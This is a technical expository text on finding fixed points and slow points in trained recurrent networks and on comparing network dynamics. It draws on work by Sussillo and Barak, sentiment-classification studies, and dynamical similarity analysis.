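Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three independent bits. Each bit had its own output and its own input, which was usually zero but occasionally delivered a brief pulse of +1 or −1. The output had to take the sign of the latest pulse on its input and hold it, regardless of pulses on the other two inputs. Three bits have eight combinations, so the network needed eight memories.

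They drove the network through every transition between memories and drew 600 states at random from the resulting trajectories. Then they set the input to zero and minimized q starting from each one. The search found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each memory. Another 16 are saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. The other two have four unstable directions each.

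If the memories are the corners of a cube, flipping one bit means moving along an edge. The saddles lie between memories, which suggested that the network passes near them when it flips a bit. To check this, Sussillo and Barak studied the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), raising the strength of the input pulse in small increments from 0 to 1. Stronger pulses brought the trajectory closer to the saddle before it fell back to the first memory. Beyond a certain strength, it crossed over and settled at the new memory. They tested only one transition this way, but the result is hard to explain unless the saddle marks the boundary between the two memories.

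Trajectories that start near the two points with four unstable directions lead to three different memories, and Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for these points. Some pairs of memories also had more than one saddle between them. Networks that people designed to store eight patterns do not have these extra saddles, which suggests that training leaves behind structure the task doesn't need. A fixed point in the list may therefore not be part of the mechanism, and it takes an experiment like the one with the pulses to find out whether it is.

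### A network that generates sine waves

Storing bits is an easy case for the method because the network spends most of its time at fixed points, whereas a network that oscillates never comes to rest. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies between 0.1 and 0.6 radians per second, each set by a different constant input. The fastest wave repeats about every 10 seconds and the slowest about every 63.

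The input determines the frequency of the oscillation, so Sussillo and Barak kept it at its actual value instead of setting it to zero, and searched for fixed points separately for each of the 51 input values. Every oscillation circled a fixed point in the middle of its loop. The four slowest also had a second fixed point outside the loop, which Sussillo and Barak set aside because the central one matched the pattern of the other oscillations.

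Each central point had two unstable directions and 198 stable ones. The eigenvalues of the unstable pair are complex, so the state spirals outward. In continuous time, the imaginary part of such an eigenvalue is the speed of rotation in radians per unit of time, and for all 51 points it closely matched the frequency the network had learned. The linear approximation could have been inaccurate, because the network's path runs far from the fixed point. Sussillo and Barak therefore compared the linear term with the quadratic term that linearization drops, and the linear term was at least twice as large on every trajectory.

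The linearization gives the frequency of the oscillation but not its amplitude, which depends on the nonlinearity. A linear spiral with a positive growth rate would expand forever, while the network's output stays at an amplitude of one.

### A network that averages two numbers

The third network had 100 units. It received pulses of random size between −1 and 1, separated by 5 to 30 seconds, and after each pulse it had to output the average of the last two. This requires storing two continuous values. An engineer might store them in a plane attractor, the two-dimensional version of a line attractor, with one axis for the latest pulse and one for the pulse before it.

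Training produced something close to that. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with q below 10⁻⁴. At each point, two eigenvalues were approximately zero, which in continuous time means almost no decay, and the other 98 modes decayed fast. The sheet also contained two points with q around 10⁻²¹. Sussillo and Barak acknowledge that these might be ghosts but call them fixed points, because at that speed the difference has no practical consequence.

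When the network ran for 1,000 seconds from points on the sheet, its state drifted visibly, and the two near-exact fixed points shaped the drift. A normal trial lasts about 30 seconds, too short for the drift to matter much. The network's memory is therefore good enough for the intervals it was trained on but would fail over much longer ones. A list of exact fixed points alone would not have explained this.

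Sussillo and Barak then tested how much of the computation the linear descriptions capture. They collected 2,000 slow points and replaced the network with a chain of linear systems. At each moment, the simulation found the slow point nearest to the current state and used that point's linear rule for the next small step. After a new pulse, the network has to store the new value as the latest one and move the previous latest value into the older slot. The chain reproduced the storage of the new value with a mean squared error of 0.0067 and the transfer of the previous one with an error of 0.074.

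On a scale from −1 to 1, these correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27. The chain stores the new value well but shifts the old one only roughly. The full network simulated the one-second pulse, and the linear systems simulated only the 20 seconds after it. This made the chain's task easier, because the pulse pushes the state far from the slow points, where linearization can be inaccurate.

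Finally, Sussillo and Barak added random noise to the network's connections to test the method's robustness, which made the stored values drift faster. The search still found the sheet in roughly the same place, though q was higher throughout, so the method does not depend on a perfectly tuned network.

All three results come from small networks trained on tasks that could obviously be solved with attractors or oscillations. Sussillo and Barak call the tasks "intentionally simple" and say it remained to be seen whether the technique would help with higher-dimensional problems. They expected this to depend on the task, because the task and its inputs influence how many dimensions the network's state occupies.

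### Software and the choice of tolerance

In 2018 Matthew Golub and David Sussillo released FixedPointFinder, a toolbox that carries out this kind of search for networks written in TensorFlow, a common machine-learning framework. It made the method much easier to apply, but the search can still miss fixed points. A user can verify a reported fixed point by applying the network's update rule to it and measuring how far it moves, but this check doesn't show whether the search missed others.

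*JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring recurrent networks from neural recordings. To check whether the method recovers fixed points, the team applied it to a simulated network that receives a direction, stores it and then produces a response. The inputs stay constant within each of the task's four periods but change between them, so the team treated each period as a separate autonomous system with its own fixed points. In both the inferred network and the original, a modified version of FixedPointFinder found a single central point during the waiting period and then a rough ring of points for the different directions. The team compared the arrangements by eye in a plot of a few principal components.

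They then applied the method to 117 neurons from the motor cortex of macaques reaching for one of eight targets. The inferred networks had stable fixed points that clustered by reach direction, and the neural trajectories ended near them.

Jamkhandi and colleagues used a speed tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ to accept points for the simulated task and loosened it to 10⁻⁹ for the recordings. The fixed-point finder in canns, a Python library, has a default tolerance of 10⁻¹² on q. None of these values is wrong, but two analysts using different tolerances can get different lists of fixed points from the same network. Such a list is therefore hard to interpret without the tolerance and the task length, which together determine whether the remaining motion at those points matters.

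### Following a curve from one fixed point to the next

In *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, Katz and Reggia (2016) describe a search for fixed points that does not rely on hundreds of separate starting points. They choose a direction c and consider all the states where the velocity is zero or points along c, forward or backward. For a suitable c, these states form a curve called a directional fiber. Every fixed point lies on this curve, because the velocity at a fixed point is zero.

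For example, in Sussillo and Barak's first two-variable system, let c be (1, 0), the horizontal direction. The velocity is horizontal wherever ẋ₂ is zero, which is the line x₂ = x₁/2. Along that line the horizontal velocity is (1 − x₁²)x₁/2, which is zero at x₁ = −1, 0 and 1, so following the line leads to both attractors and the saddle. The vertical direction would be a bad choice because it gives three lines that cross, and at a crossing there is no unique way to continue. Katz and Reggia exclude such directions through conditions on c.

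In a real network, the fiber is a curve in a high-dimensional space, and a computer follows it in small steps. If a step is too long, the computer could jump to a different part of the curve or turn back. For networks with tanh units and an invertible weight matrix, Katz and Reggia derive a step size that provably prevents this, so each numerical step reaches the same point as following the fiber continuously would.

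They also replace the arbitrary tolerance with a calculated one. For each candidate point, they calculate the largest velocity that rounding errors alone could produce, and reject the point if its measured velocity is larger. They treat two accepted points as the same if every coordinate agrees to within 2⁻²¹, about half a millionth.

The guarantee applies to each step of the walk, but it doesn't ensure that the walk finds every fixed point. On one network of 64 units, the walk found 694 fixed points that a baseline solver missed, and the baseline found 476 that the walk missed, so the network had at least 1,170. (The baseline, like Sussillo and Barak's method, can also end at slow points.) The walk probably missed points because a fiber can consist of several separate pieces, and a walk along one piece never reaches the others.

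### Exact searches in piecewise-linear networks

We can list every fixed point of some networks, such as those in which every unit uses a function made of straight pieces. One such function is the ReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. For each pattern of units above and below their thresholds, the network is linear, so we can find its fixed point by solving a system of linear equations. If the solution has the pattern we assumed, it is a fixed point of the network. If not, it is a "virtual" fixed point that the network doesn't have.

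Checking every pattern would find every fixed point, but a network with N units has 2^N patterns. For 128 units, that is about 3 × 10³⁸, far too many to check.

SCYFI, an algorithm that Lukas Eisenmann and colleagues published in 2023, searches for fixed points without trying every pattern. It starts with a random pattern and solves the equations. If the solution is virtual, it switches to that solution's pattern and tries again. After a set number of failures, it restarts from a new random pattern. The points it finds are exact, but it may miss some, depending on the network.

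Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) note in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* that this search provably converges in linear time when the weights are small enough, a condition that ensures one update never moves two states further apart. But the proof is strongest when the update always brings states strictly closer together, which is also when the search is easiest, because the network then has only one fixed point.

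Pals and colleagues found a way to make the exhaustive search feasible for low-rank networks. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions in which the recurrent connections can push the state. In a rank-2 network, all the recurrent input lies in a plane, however many units the network has. Any part of the state outside that plane receives no recurrent input and decays to zero, so every fixed point must lie in the plane.

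Each unit's threshold is a straight line in the plane, separating the points where the unit is on from those where it is off. Together, these lines divide the plane into regions, each corresponding to one pattern that can occur. One line makes two regions. A second line crosses the first and makes four. A third crosses both, passing through three regions and splitting each in two, which makes seven. Each new line adds only as many regions as it passes through, so the number grows with the square of the number of units instead of doubling with each one. For 128 units, it is at most 8,257.

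For a network of rank R, the same argument with R dimensions gives at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, R)

regions, where C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r units out of N. For a fixed rank, this grows in proportion to N^R. Finding the regions takes a similar amount of work, because each corner where R thresholds meet requires solving one more small system of equations. Functions with several kinks add more thresholds per unit but do not change the power of N.

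Pals and colleagues compared their exact search method with SCYFI on a low-rank network that had learned to remember an angle. Their method found all 17 fixed points, while SCYFI generally missed some after the same number of matrix inversions. On a similar network with 128 units, SCYFI did not find them all before the experiment ended. Pals and colleagues suspect that random starting patterns tend to lead SCYFI to the same few solutions. When they restricted the starting patterns to those that can occur, SCYFI did better in at least some cases.

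The rank has to be small, however, because a network of 128 units already has up to 276 million regions at rank 5. The method also doesn't apply to tanh units, or to the LSTM and the GRU, whose gates are smooth functions. Researchers who want the guarantee generally have to build the network for it, as Pals and colleagues did when they fitted low-rank networks to brain recordings.

An exhaustive search for fixed points does not find slow points, even if it finds every fixed point. It can detect a true line attractor in a region where the exact equations have no unique solution, but training seldom produces one because that requires an eigenvalue of exactly zero. In a network like the one that averages two numbers, the search would return at most a couple of isolated points and miss the sheet of slow points that stores the values.

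## How recurrent networks classify the sentiment of a text

In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained recurrent networks to judge whether restaurant reviews were favourable, then searched the networks for fixed points. Unlike Sussillo and Barak's three tasks, this one doesn't obviously require attractors or oscillations, since it depends on thousands of words and how they combine.

The team used four designs of recurrent network. The simplest is usually called a vanilla network. The other three, the LSTM, the GRU and the Update Gate RNN, add gates, which are learned factors that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. The team trained each design on three collections: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 single sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Each network read a text one token at a time and classified it as positive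 or negative at the end. The designs were standard for text at the time, but the networks were tiny compared with current language models, and each could do only one task.

The natural comparison is a bag-of-words classifier, which gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. It classified 93.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 95.8% for the GRU and 95.1% for the LSTM, and on IMDB it did better than all four networks. A network could therefore do well just by learning to add up favourable and unfavourable words.

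### A line that stores the running verdict

The team's main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, whose hidden states vary mostly along two or three directions. Before training, the states spread over many more dimensions, so training produces this simpler arrangement. The trained network's state starts near the middle of this low-dimensional region. As the network reads, the state moves gradually toward one end for a favourable review and toward the other for an unfavourable one.

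To check whether these states lie near fixed points, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the network from randomly chosen states it had visited and gave it no further input. Each time, the state almost stopped changing within a few steps. They then minimized the speed, as Sussillo and Barak had done, and found about 500 points where the state hardly moves. These points lie along a curve that runs in nearly the same direction as the readout vector, the set of weights that turns the final state into the output. The state's position along the curve therefore corresponds to the network's current prediction of the text's sentiment.

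The eigenvalues also fit a line attractor. The slowest mode at these points had a time constant of around 1,000 tokens, the next two around 100, and the rest decayed faster. Over the length of an average Yelp review, about 175 words, the slowest mode keeps about 84% of what the first word contributed, while the next two each keep about 17%.

### Adding up the words

Near a fixed point, a word x displaces the state by J_inp x. Most of this displacement soon decays. The part that lasts is

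push(x) = ℓ · J_inp x

where ℓ is the selection vector, the left eigenvector of the slowest mode. In the LSTM, the lasting push ran closely along the line of fixed points.

To test whether the pushes match the meanings of words, the team used a separate bag-of-words classifier to pick out positive, negative and neutral words. At fixed points all along the line, positive words pushed the state one way, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it.

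Take the review "Friendly staff and great coffee, but the soup was cold and bland." Suppose that four of its words have the pushes below, that the other eight have none, and that the stored total shrinks by a factor of 0.99 with each further word. (The pushes are invented for illustration.)

| Word | Push | Words that follow | What remains at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | +0.80 | 11 | +0.72 |
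| great | +1.00 | 8 | +0.92 |
| cold | −0.50 | 2 | −0.49 |
| bland | −0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |

The total is 0.25, so the verdict is narrowly positive. Without decay, the total would be higher, at 0.40, because decay weakens the early praise more than the late complaints.

In a long review, the rate of decay can determine whether the network classifies the review as positive or negative. Suppose a review contains "horrible", with a push of −2, and a hundred words later "good", with a push of +1. With a decay factor of 0.99 per word, the first push has decayed to −0.73 by then, so the total is positive. With a factor of 0.999, which corresponds to the LSTM's time constant of about 1,000 tokens, it has decayed only to −1.81, so the total is negative.

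### How closely the linear account fits

Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured the fit by using the linear rule at the nearest fixed point to predict each next state from the LSTM's actual current state, then comparing the prediction with the true next state. The typical error was around 10% of the length of the state vector. This measure is lenient because, when the state moves only a little at each step, guessing that it doesn't move might also give a small error.

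When the linear system ran for many steps on its own predictions, its errors accumulated, and it classified reviews much worse than the LSTM. But a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the poor performance came from the accumulated error, not from the task being too hard for a linear rule. The linearization is good enough to show what the network does with a word, but not to replace the network.

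The team found the same mechanism across network designs and datasets, except in the vanilla network trained on Yelp. That network had an unstable oscillation and was less accurate than the bag-of-words classifier.

### How "not" changes the words after it

If each word always had the same effect on a network's estimate of sentiment, the network would read "not bad" as negative. The gated networks classified Yelp reviews more accurately than this would allow, and the 2019 team suspected that a second mechanism handled such phrases. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) looked for this mechanism in the pair's most accurate network, a GRU. When they shuffled the words of the test reviews, the GRU's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, to roughly that of a bag-of-words classifier.

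They first trained a GRU on an invented language, where they knew the right answer. The language had five ordinary words with values from −2 to 2, a word like "extremely" that doubled the value of the next word, and a word like "not" that reversed the signs of the next four values. The GRU was trained to keep a running total, which it stored on a line attractor. The two modifiers moved the state off the line for exactly as long as they were supposed to last, which was one step for "extremely" and four for "not".

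The sideways move matters because J_inp depends on where the state is, so the same word pushes the state differently when the state is off the line. A linear prediction of this changed push matched its actual effect on the output to about 92%. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo could also disable each modifier separately. Removing the part of the state along one fast-decaying mode disabled "extremely", and removing the part along a pair of oscillating modes disabled "not".

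The researchers did not know which words in the real reviews were modifiers, so they measured how much J_inp changed after each of the 10,000 most common words. The words that changed it most included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". They also included "zero" and "worst", which look less like modifiers, although "zero" matters in "zero stars".

The words "not" and "extremely" pushed the GRU's state off the line, and it returned over 5 to 10 words. Two dimensions captured 96% of the variation in these displacements, with negating words in one part of the plane and intensifying words in another. The average time constants in the two directions were 2.6 and 4.3 tokens, which roughly agrees with how far human annotators think a negation reaches.

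A simplified formula shows how the mechanism works:

push = a + m · b

Here a is the word's ordinary push, m is the state's distance from the line, and b is the effect of that distance on the word's push. Suppose that "good" has a = 1 and b = −2, that "not" sets m to 1, and that m shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each word. In "not good", the push of "good" is 1 − 2 = −1. With three neutral words between them, m falls to 0.51 and the push is about −0.02, so the negation cancels the praise without reversing it. With ten neutral words between them, the push returns to 0.79. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted a formula of this kind to the changes in J_inp they had measured. It explained 83% of the variation with one correction term and 98% with three.

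### Testing the mechanism by changing the state

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested this account by interfering with the GRU as it ran. At every step, they removed the part of its state that lay in the three main modifier directions. The network then treated "awesome", "not awesome" and "extremely awesome" almost alike, but it still added up the sentiment of ordinary words. Over the whole test set, its accuracy dropped about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing three random directions made almost no difference.

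The account explains the network's behaviour, rather than just describing where its states lie, because we can use it to predict how a word will shift the output before the network reads it, and which change to the state will disable negation without affecting the rest of the computation. We could make neither prediction from a plot in which favourable and unfavourable reviews form separate clusters.

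The two researchers also used what they had learned to improve a simpler model, a bag-of-words classifier that got 93.57% of Yelp reviews right. Adding 400 modifier words whose effects decay over time raised its accuracy to 95.40%, and treating the beginning and end of a review specially raised it to 95.63%. The GRU reached 95.84%, so these changes closed about 90% of the gap. On IMDB the improved classifier reached 90.75%, better than the GRU but worse than the LSTM.

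The analysis also found effects specific to the beginning and end of a review. The GRU's starting state lies off the line, where it intensifies the opening words as "extremely" would. Moving it out of the two main modifier directions lowered accuracy on the test set by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 correct answers. The last words of a review also count for more, because a word's effect on the output is larger at first and takes around 50 tokens to settle to its lasting level. Adding 50 blank tokens to the end of every review, to give the effects time to settle, reduced the number of correct answers by only 20.

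The shuffling test suggests that context adds four percentage points of accuracy, but the GRU is only 2.3 points more accurate than the bag-of-words classifier. By either measure, most of the accuracy comes from the running total. Shuffling probably exaggerates the contribution of context, because it can put "not" in front of an unrelated word, and the network then wrongly reverses that word's sentiment.

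### More than two classes

Classifying a text as positive or negative requires only one running total. Aitken and colleagues studied tasks with more classes, using networks of the three gated designs with 256 units (512 state variables for the LSTM). When the networks classified news articles into three categories, their states and slow points filled a rough triangle with one category at each corner. The word "football" pushed the state toward the Sports corner, while most words hardly moved it. Two modes lasted about as long as an article, and the others decayed within a few tokens.

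One might expect three classes to need three running totals. But the network converts its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class i the probability

p_i = exp(y_i) / (exp(y_1) + … + exp(y_N))

where y_i is the score of class i. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of (5, 3, 2) and (4, 2, 1) are equivalent. Only the differences between scores matter, and N scores have N − 1 independent differences.

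The resulting shape is a simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, as with sentiment, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Aitken and colleagues confirmed the pattern in an artificial language with up to ten classes. With N classes, N − 1 dimensions held more than 95% of the variance. GRUs and LSTMs trained on news in four categories produced the expected tetrahedron, but Update Gate RNNs produced a square.

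The simplex rule changes when the classes are related or when several can apply at once. Networks trained to predict one of five star ratings used only two dimensions, which held over 98% of the variance, instead of the four expected under the rule. One dimension roughly tracks whether the words are good or bad, and the other how strong they are. "Okay" is therefore evidence for three stars and not just an absence of evidence, and no number of weak words like "poor" has the same effect as one "horrible". If a text can have several labels, such as two emotions, each label needs its own total, and N labels give an N-dimensional cube.

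Aitken and colleagues could estimate the number of dimensions from the training data alone. They counted how often each word occurs in each class, then used singular value decomposition, a method related to principal component analysis, to find how many independent patterns the table of counts contains. For the star ratings, two patterns explained more than 95% of the variation.

A strong training penalty on large weights flattened the tetrahedron for the four news categories (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech) into a square. The word statistics also explain which categories ended up at opposite corners. Words that count toward Sports tend to count against Business (a correlation of −0.81) and, less strongly, against Sci/Tech (−0.61). Across 30 training runs, Sports ended up opposite Business 26 times, opposite Sci/Tech four times and never opposite World.

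However, integration along slow directions cannot fully explain even classification. When the team raised the penalty further in networks that predict star ratings, the slow modes disappeared, yet the networks still did better than chance, and the team could not say how. They also point out that integration alone cannot solve language modelling or translation, though it may be one component of the solution. A total of the evidence so far leaves out most of the information required to choose the next word, such as the order of the words just before it.

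### Recognizing what a user wants

Voice assistants have to classify requests by intent, such as getting the weather or playing music. In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) analyzed very small networks, many with 10 to 20 units, trained on SNIPS, a dataset of 14,484 requests divided almost equally among seven intents.

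The final states formed seven clear clusters, one for each intent. Each intent's readout vector pointed almost exactly at its cluster, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.96, where 1 means perfect alignment. The simplex rule predicts six dimensions for seven intents, but many of the networks needed only four or five, with no loss of accuracy. Fewer dimensions can be enough because seven clusters spaced around a circle, for example, would need only two, and seven readout vectors pointing outward could still separate them.

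The fixed points are harder to reconcile with the earlier results, which showed a continuous sheet of slow points. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found three to five separate attractors, with saddle points between them, in each of the four networks whose fixed points they list. One GRU had three attractors for its seven intents, so at least four intents had no attractor of their own. The requests are short, so the state may not need to settle before the network answers. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues leave the role of the fixed points to future work, so we don't yet know whether the attractors are part of the mechanism.

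Real requests are rarely spread so evenly across intents. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, therefore added ATIS, a set of 5,871 requests for flight information with 26 intents. Almost 74% of the requests share a single intent, and the rarest intent has one example. A network that always chose the most common intent would be right about 74% of the time, so overall accuracy is not very informative. The researchers scored groups of intents separately for this reason.

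The geometry became less regular under these conditions, and the clusters for rare intents degraded. Aitken and colleagues had seen a similar effect with Reddit comments labelled by emotion. With two labels, the networks matched the pattern from artificial data only after the researchers balanced the data. With three unbalanced labels, the slow points were roughly two-dimensional, whereas the cube rule predicts three dimensions.

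Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues examine separately whether an intent's final states are separated from those of other intents and whether its readout vector points toward them. They identify four patterns that explain why a network does better on some intents than on others. The distinction between separation and readout direction would also matter for detecting rare events from hidden states. If an intent's states form a separate cluster and the only problem is that the readout vector doesn't point toward it, a probe could probably still recover the intent. If the states are mixed in with those of a common intent, a simple probe is likely to miss the intent too.

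## Whether the same account holds across networks and tasks

Training the same network twice from different random initial weights produces different final weights. If the two networks' dynamics also had nothing in common, a monitor built for one would be useless for the other, and every new model would need its own analysis. Nearly all the sentiment networks developed a line attractor, which is some reason for optimism, but they all did one kind of task.

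In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger test, training 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered the same four designs as the sentiment networks, two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes from 64 to 256 units, and four strengths of penalty on large weights. The team trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts. Two of the tasks were Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory and sine-wave tasks. The third was a version of the monkeys' motion and colour task, in which the network adds up one of two noisy signals and ignores the other.

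### Shared fixed points, different geometry

The team compared geometry by running two networks on the same inputs and keeping the principal components that held about 95% of the variance in each. They then looked for the linear transformations that made the two sets of states correlate as strongly as possible. On this measure, networks clustered by design and activation function, even though all did the task well.

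In one example from the third task, a trained tanh network correlated better on the same measure with untrained networks than with a trained ReLU network. The untrained networks can't do the task, so high geometric similarity is poor evidence that two networks compute the same thing.

The team compared fixed points in the three-bit networks by starting each network 100 times from states near each of its fixed points and recording where it ended up. This gave a table of probabilities with one row per fixed point. The tables were very similar across designs and activation functions. The typical network had eight attractors with saddles between them, like Sussillo and Barak's.

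This comparison only works if two networks have the same number of fixed points, so the team discarded the networks with an unusual number, which were less than 10% of the total. That is reasonable for a survey, but the discarded networks matter to someone who wants to reuse a monitor, because a monitor developed on the other networks may not work on them.

The other two tasks gave similar but less clear-cut results. Every architecture generated sine waves by circling a single fixed point for each frequency (the team left out LSTMs with ReLU units, which failed to train). On the third task, every architecture had an approximate line attractor, but the arrangement of points along it differed somewhat between tanh and ReLU networks. The vanilla networks added up the evidence in a single mode with an eigenvalue of about 1, while the gated networks spread the sum over many slow modes. A monitor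 that tracked only the slowest mode would therefore capture the whole sum in a vanilla network but only part of it in a GRU.

Someone who has found the line attractor in one network knows what to look for in another, but still has to find it again, because it lies along a different direction in each network's state space.

### One task, several solutions

Other researchers have found networks that solve the same task in different ways. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, began with a network of two units and four weights. Its state starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) ten time units later. They trained 10,000 copies from random weights and picked out three that work differently. One has an attractor near the target. Another has a limit cycle there, a closed loop that attracts nearby trajectories. The third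 passes through the target at the right moment and then decays to zero. All three perform the trained task, and their differences show up only if the networks keep running afterwards.

The team then trained 400 vanilla networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In one, the network receives a "Ready" pulse, then a "Set" pulse 20 to 50 steps later, and must produce a "Go" pulse after another interval of the same length. Some networks use separate regions of state space for the two intervals. Others use a single path that ends in "Go", and the "Set" pulse moves the state back to an earlier point on it. If "Set" comes later than it did in training, a network of the second kind can reach the end of the path and produce "Go" before "Set" arrives.

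In another task, the network compares the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay. Some networks hold the size of the first pulse at slow points, and others hold it in limit cycles. Both kinds do well within the training range, but the output of a limit-cycle network begins to oscillate with larger pulses and longer delays.

Turner and colleagues sorted the networks by compressing each one's dynamics into a small graph that shows which regions of state space lead to which others, with and without input. On the Ready-Set-Go task, four types of graph covered 93% of the 400 networks. The mix of solutions depended on the network's design, and the most common solution among GRUs did not appear in any of the 400 vanilla networks.

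This is a problem for monitoring because the networks behave alike on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones, where a warning would be most valuable. Predictions of a network's type from its activity on ordinary trials were better than chance, but they mixed up two types that differ only in what happens after the "Go" pulse.

The 2019 result is compatible with this one. Turner and colleagues also tested the task of adding up one signal while ignoring another, and there the networks differed only in degree. They suspect that the 2019 tasks leave less freedom because those tasks require a correct output at every step, while their own require one only at the end. The sentiment networks mostly worked the same way even though they also answered only at the end. But a review can stop after any word, so in practice those networks needed a usable answer throughout. Turner and colleagues' explanation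 is plausible, but nobody has established it.

Earlier training also matters. Xu and Barak (2020), in *Implementing inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attrractors*, trained networks of 512 units to steer an agent to a reward in a square arena where it could see only the eight neighbouring squares. They had first trained some networks mainly to track the agent's position and others mainly to remember which wall it had last touched, and left the rest random. Training on the navigation task changed only the output weights, so the attractors had to come from the earlier stage.

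A typical position network had smooth sheets of slow points, on which nearby states corresponded to nearby places in the arena. A typical wall network had four separate slow points, one per wall. The search found no slow points in a random network. The position networks did better when obstacles appeared in new places, and the wall networks did better when the arena was stretched. An analyst who knew only the final task could not have predicted the kind of attractor.

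Separate training runs can produce different networks even without such a difference in history. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), repeated training on one arithmetic task produced a range of solutions, and only some of the networks encoded numbers in the phase of an oscillation.

In 2025, Ann Huang and collaborators at Harvard looked for ways to predict how much networks will differ, using 3,400 networks and four tasks, including the three-bit memory and the comparison of two pulses. Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike. Larger networks were more alike in their weights, their dynamics and their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to study large models, but even the larger networks were tiny compared with a language model, and the trend may not continue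 to that scale.

### Comparing the dynamics directly

Comparing fixed points one by one is slow, and it fails when two networks have different numbers of them. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares whole systems from recordings of their states.

Its standard of sameness is conjugacy. Two systems with rules f and g are conjugate if a continuous, reversible relabelling φ of the states turns one into the other:

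φ(f(h)) = g(φ(h))

Updating a state and then relabelling it must give the same result as relabelling it and then updating it. For example, if we record the cube of the state of the one-unit network that stores a bit, its attractors are at about ±0.88 instead of ±0.957. There are still two attractors with an unstable point between them, and every original trajectory has a counterpart in the cubed states.

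Searching through all possible relabellings is hopeless, so DSA takes a shortcut. It joins each recorded state with several earlier ones into one long vector and fits a single matrix A that predicts the next such vector, using a technique called dynamic mode decomposition. For a long enough vector, one linear rule can describe nonlinear motion fairly well. DSA then measures the distance between the matrices of the two systems:

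d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

Here C can be any rotation or reflection, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distance is zero if some rotation or reflection turns one matrix into the other.

Two networks can have the same geometry but different dynamics, or the reverse. Suppose one unit adds up its inputs perfectly, h(t+1) = h(t) + x(t), and another leaks half its state at each step, h(t+1) = ½h(t) + x(t). Starting from 0, inputs of 1, 1, 1 take the first unit through the states 1, 2, 3, and inputs of 1, 1.5, 2 take the second through the same states. Comparing these states shows no difference between the units. But if noise adds 0.1 to both states, the first unit keeps the error forever, while the second halves it at each step.

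Ostrow and colleagues tested a harder case. They simulated three kinds of noisy network, one with two attractors, one with a line attractor and one with a single resting point, and chose inputs that made their average trajectories indistinguishable. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) separated the three kinds almost perfectly, while a standard geometric comparison could not, because the noise in single trials shows how the state responds to small disturbances.

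The opposite result came from 240 networks trained on the three-bit memory task. Geometric comparison grouped them according to their design, but the DSA distances between them were close to zero, in agreement with the 2019 fixed-point tables. In another test, the DSA distance stayed small as the team deformed a ring attractor, but rose sharply when they joined the ends of a line attractor to make a ring.

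### What a small or large distance means

DSA leaves out the inputs, so it can miss a difference that matters. For example, we can apply its formula directly to the rules of the two-unit network that selects motion or colour. The network's matrix has rows (1, 0) and (½, ½) in the motion context, and (½, ½) and (0, 1) in the colour context. Swapping the two units turns one matrix into the other. A swap is a reflection, so the DSA distance between the contexts is 0, even though the network keeps different evidence in each.

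Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, deal with this by fitting a second matrix for the effect of the input and aligning the two systems' responses to input over several steps. This version would tell the two contexts apart, because the swap that matches the rules also exchanges the motion input with the colour input. It is also quicker to compute, because the alignment is solved directly rather than by repeated search, but it requires the inputs or a good substitute for them. When Huang and colleagues applied it to networks trained by reinforcement learning, the networks that performed well had similar dynamics, while the weak ones varied more.

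*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) raises a deeper objection. It argues that neither a small nor a large DSA distance settles whether two systems are conjugate, because the change of coordinates that connects two equivalent systems need not act as a rotation. For example, the motion matrix and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, ½) both have a line attractor and one mode that halves at each step, and a change of coordinates turns one into the other. That change involves a shear, which no rotation can reproduce, so the DSA distance between them is about 0.38 rather than zero. For comparison, the motion matrix itself has a size of about 1.22.

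In one experiment, Godara and colleagues took a rule that shrinks every deviation by a constant factor and relabelled its states with increasingly wavy functions. The DSA distance rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8, although the rule never changed. They also describe two systems that are not conjugate but that an ideal version of DSA could not distinguish, one built on random sequences of two symbols and the other on random sequences of three. Their own alternative searches only through genuine relabellings, and its distance never rose much above 0.08 in the relabelling experiment. However, they had given it a family of relabellings that contained the right one, and nobody knows which family would do so for two trained networks.

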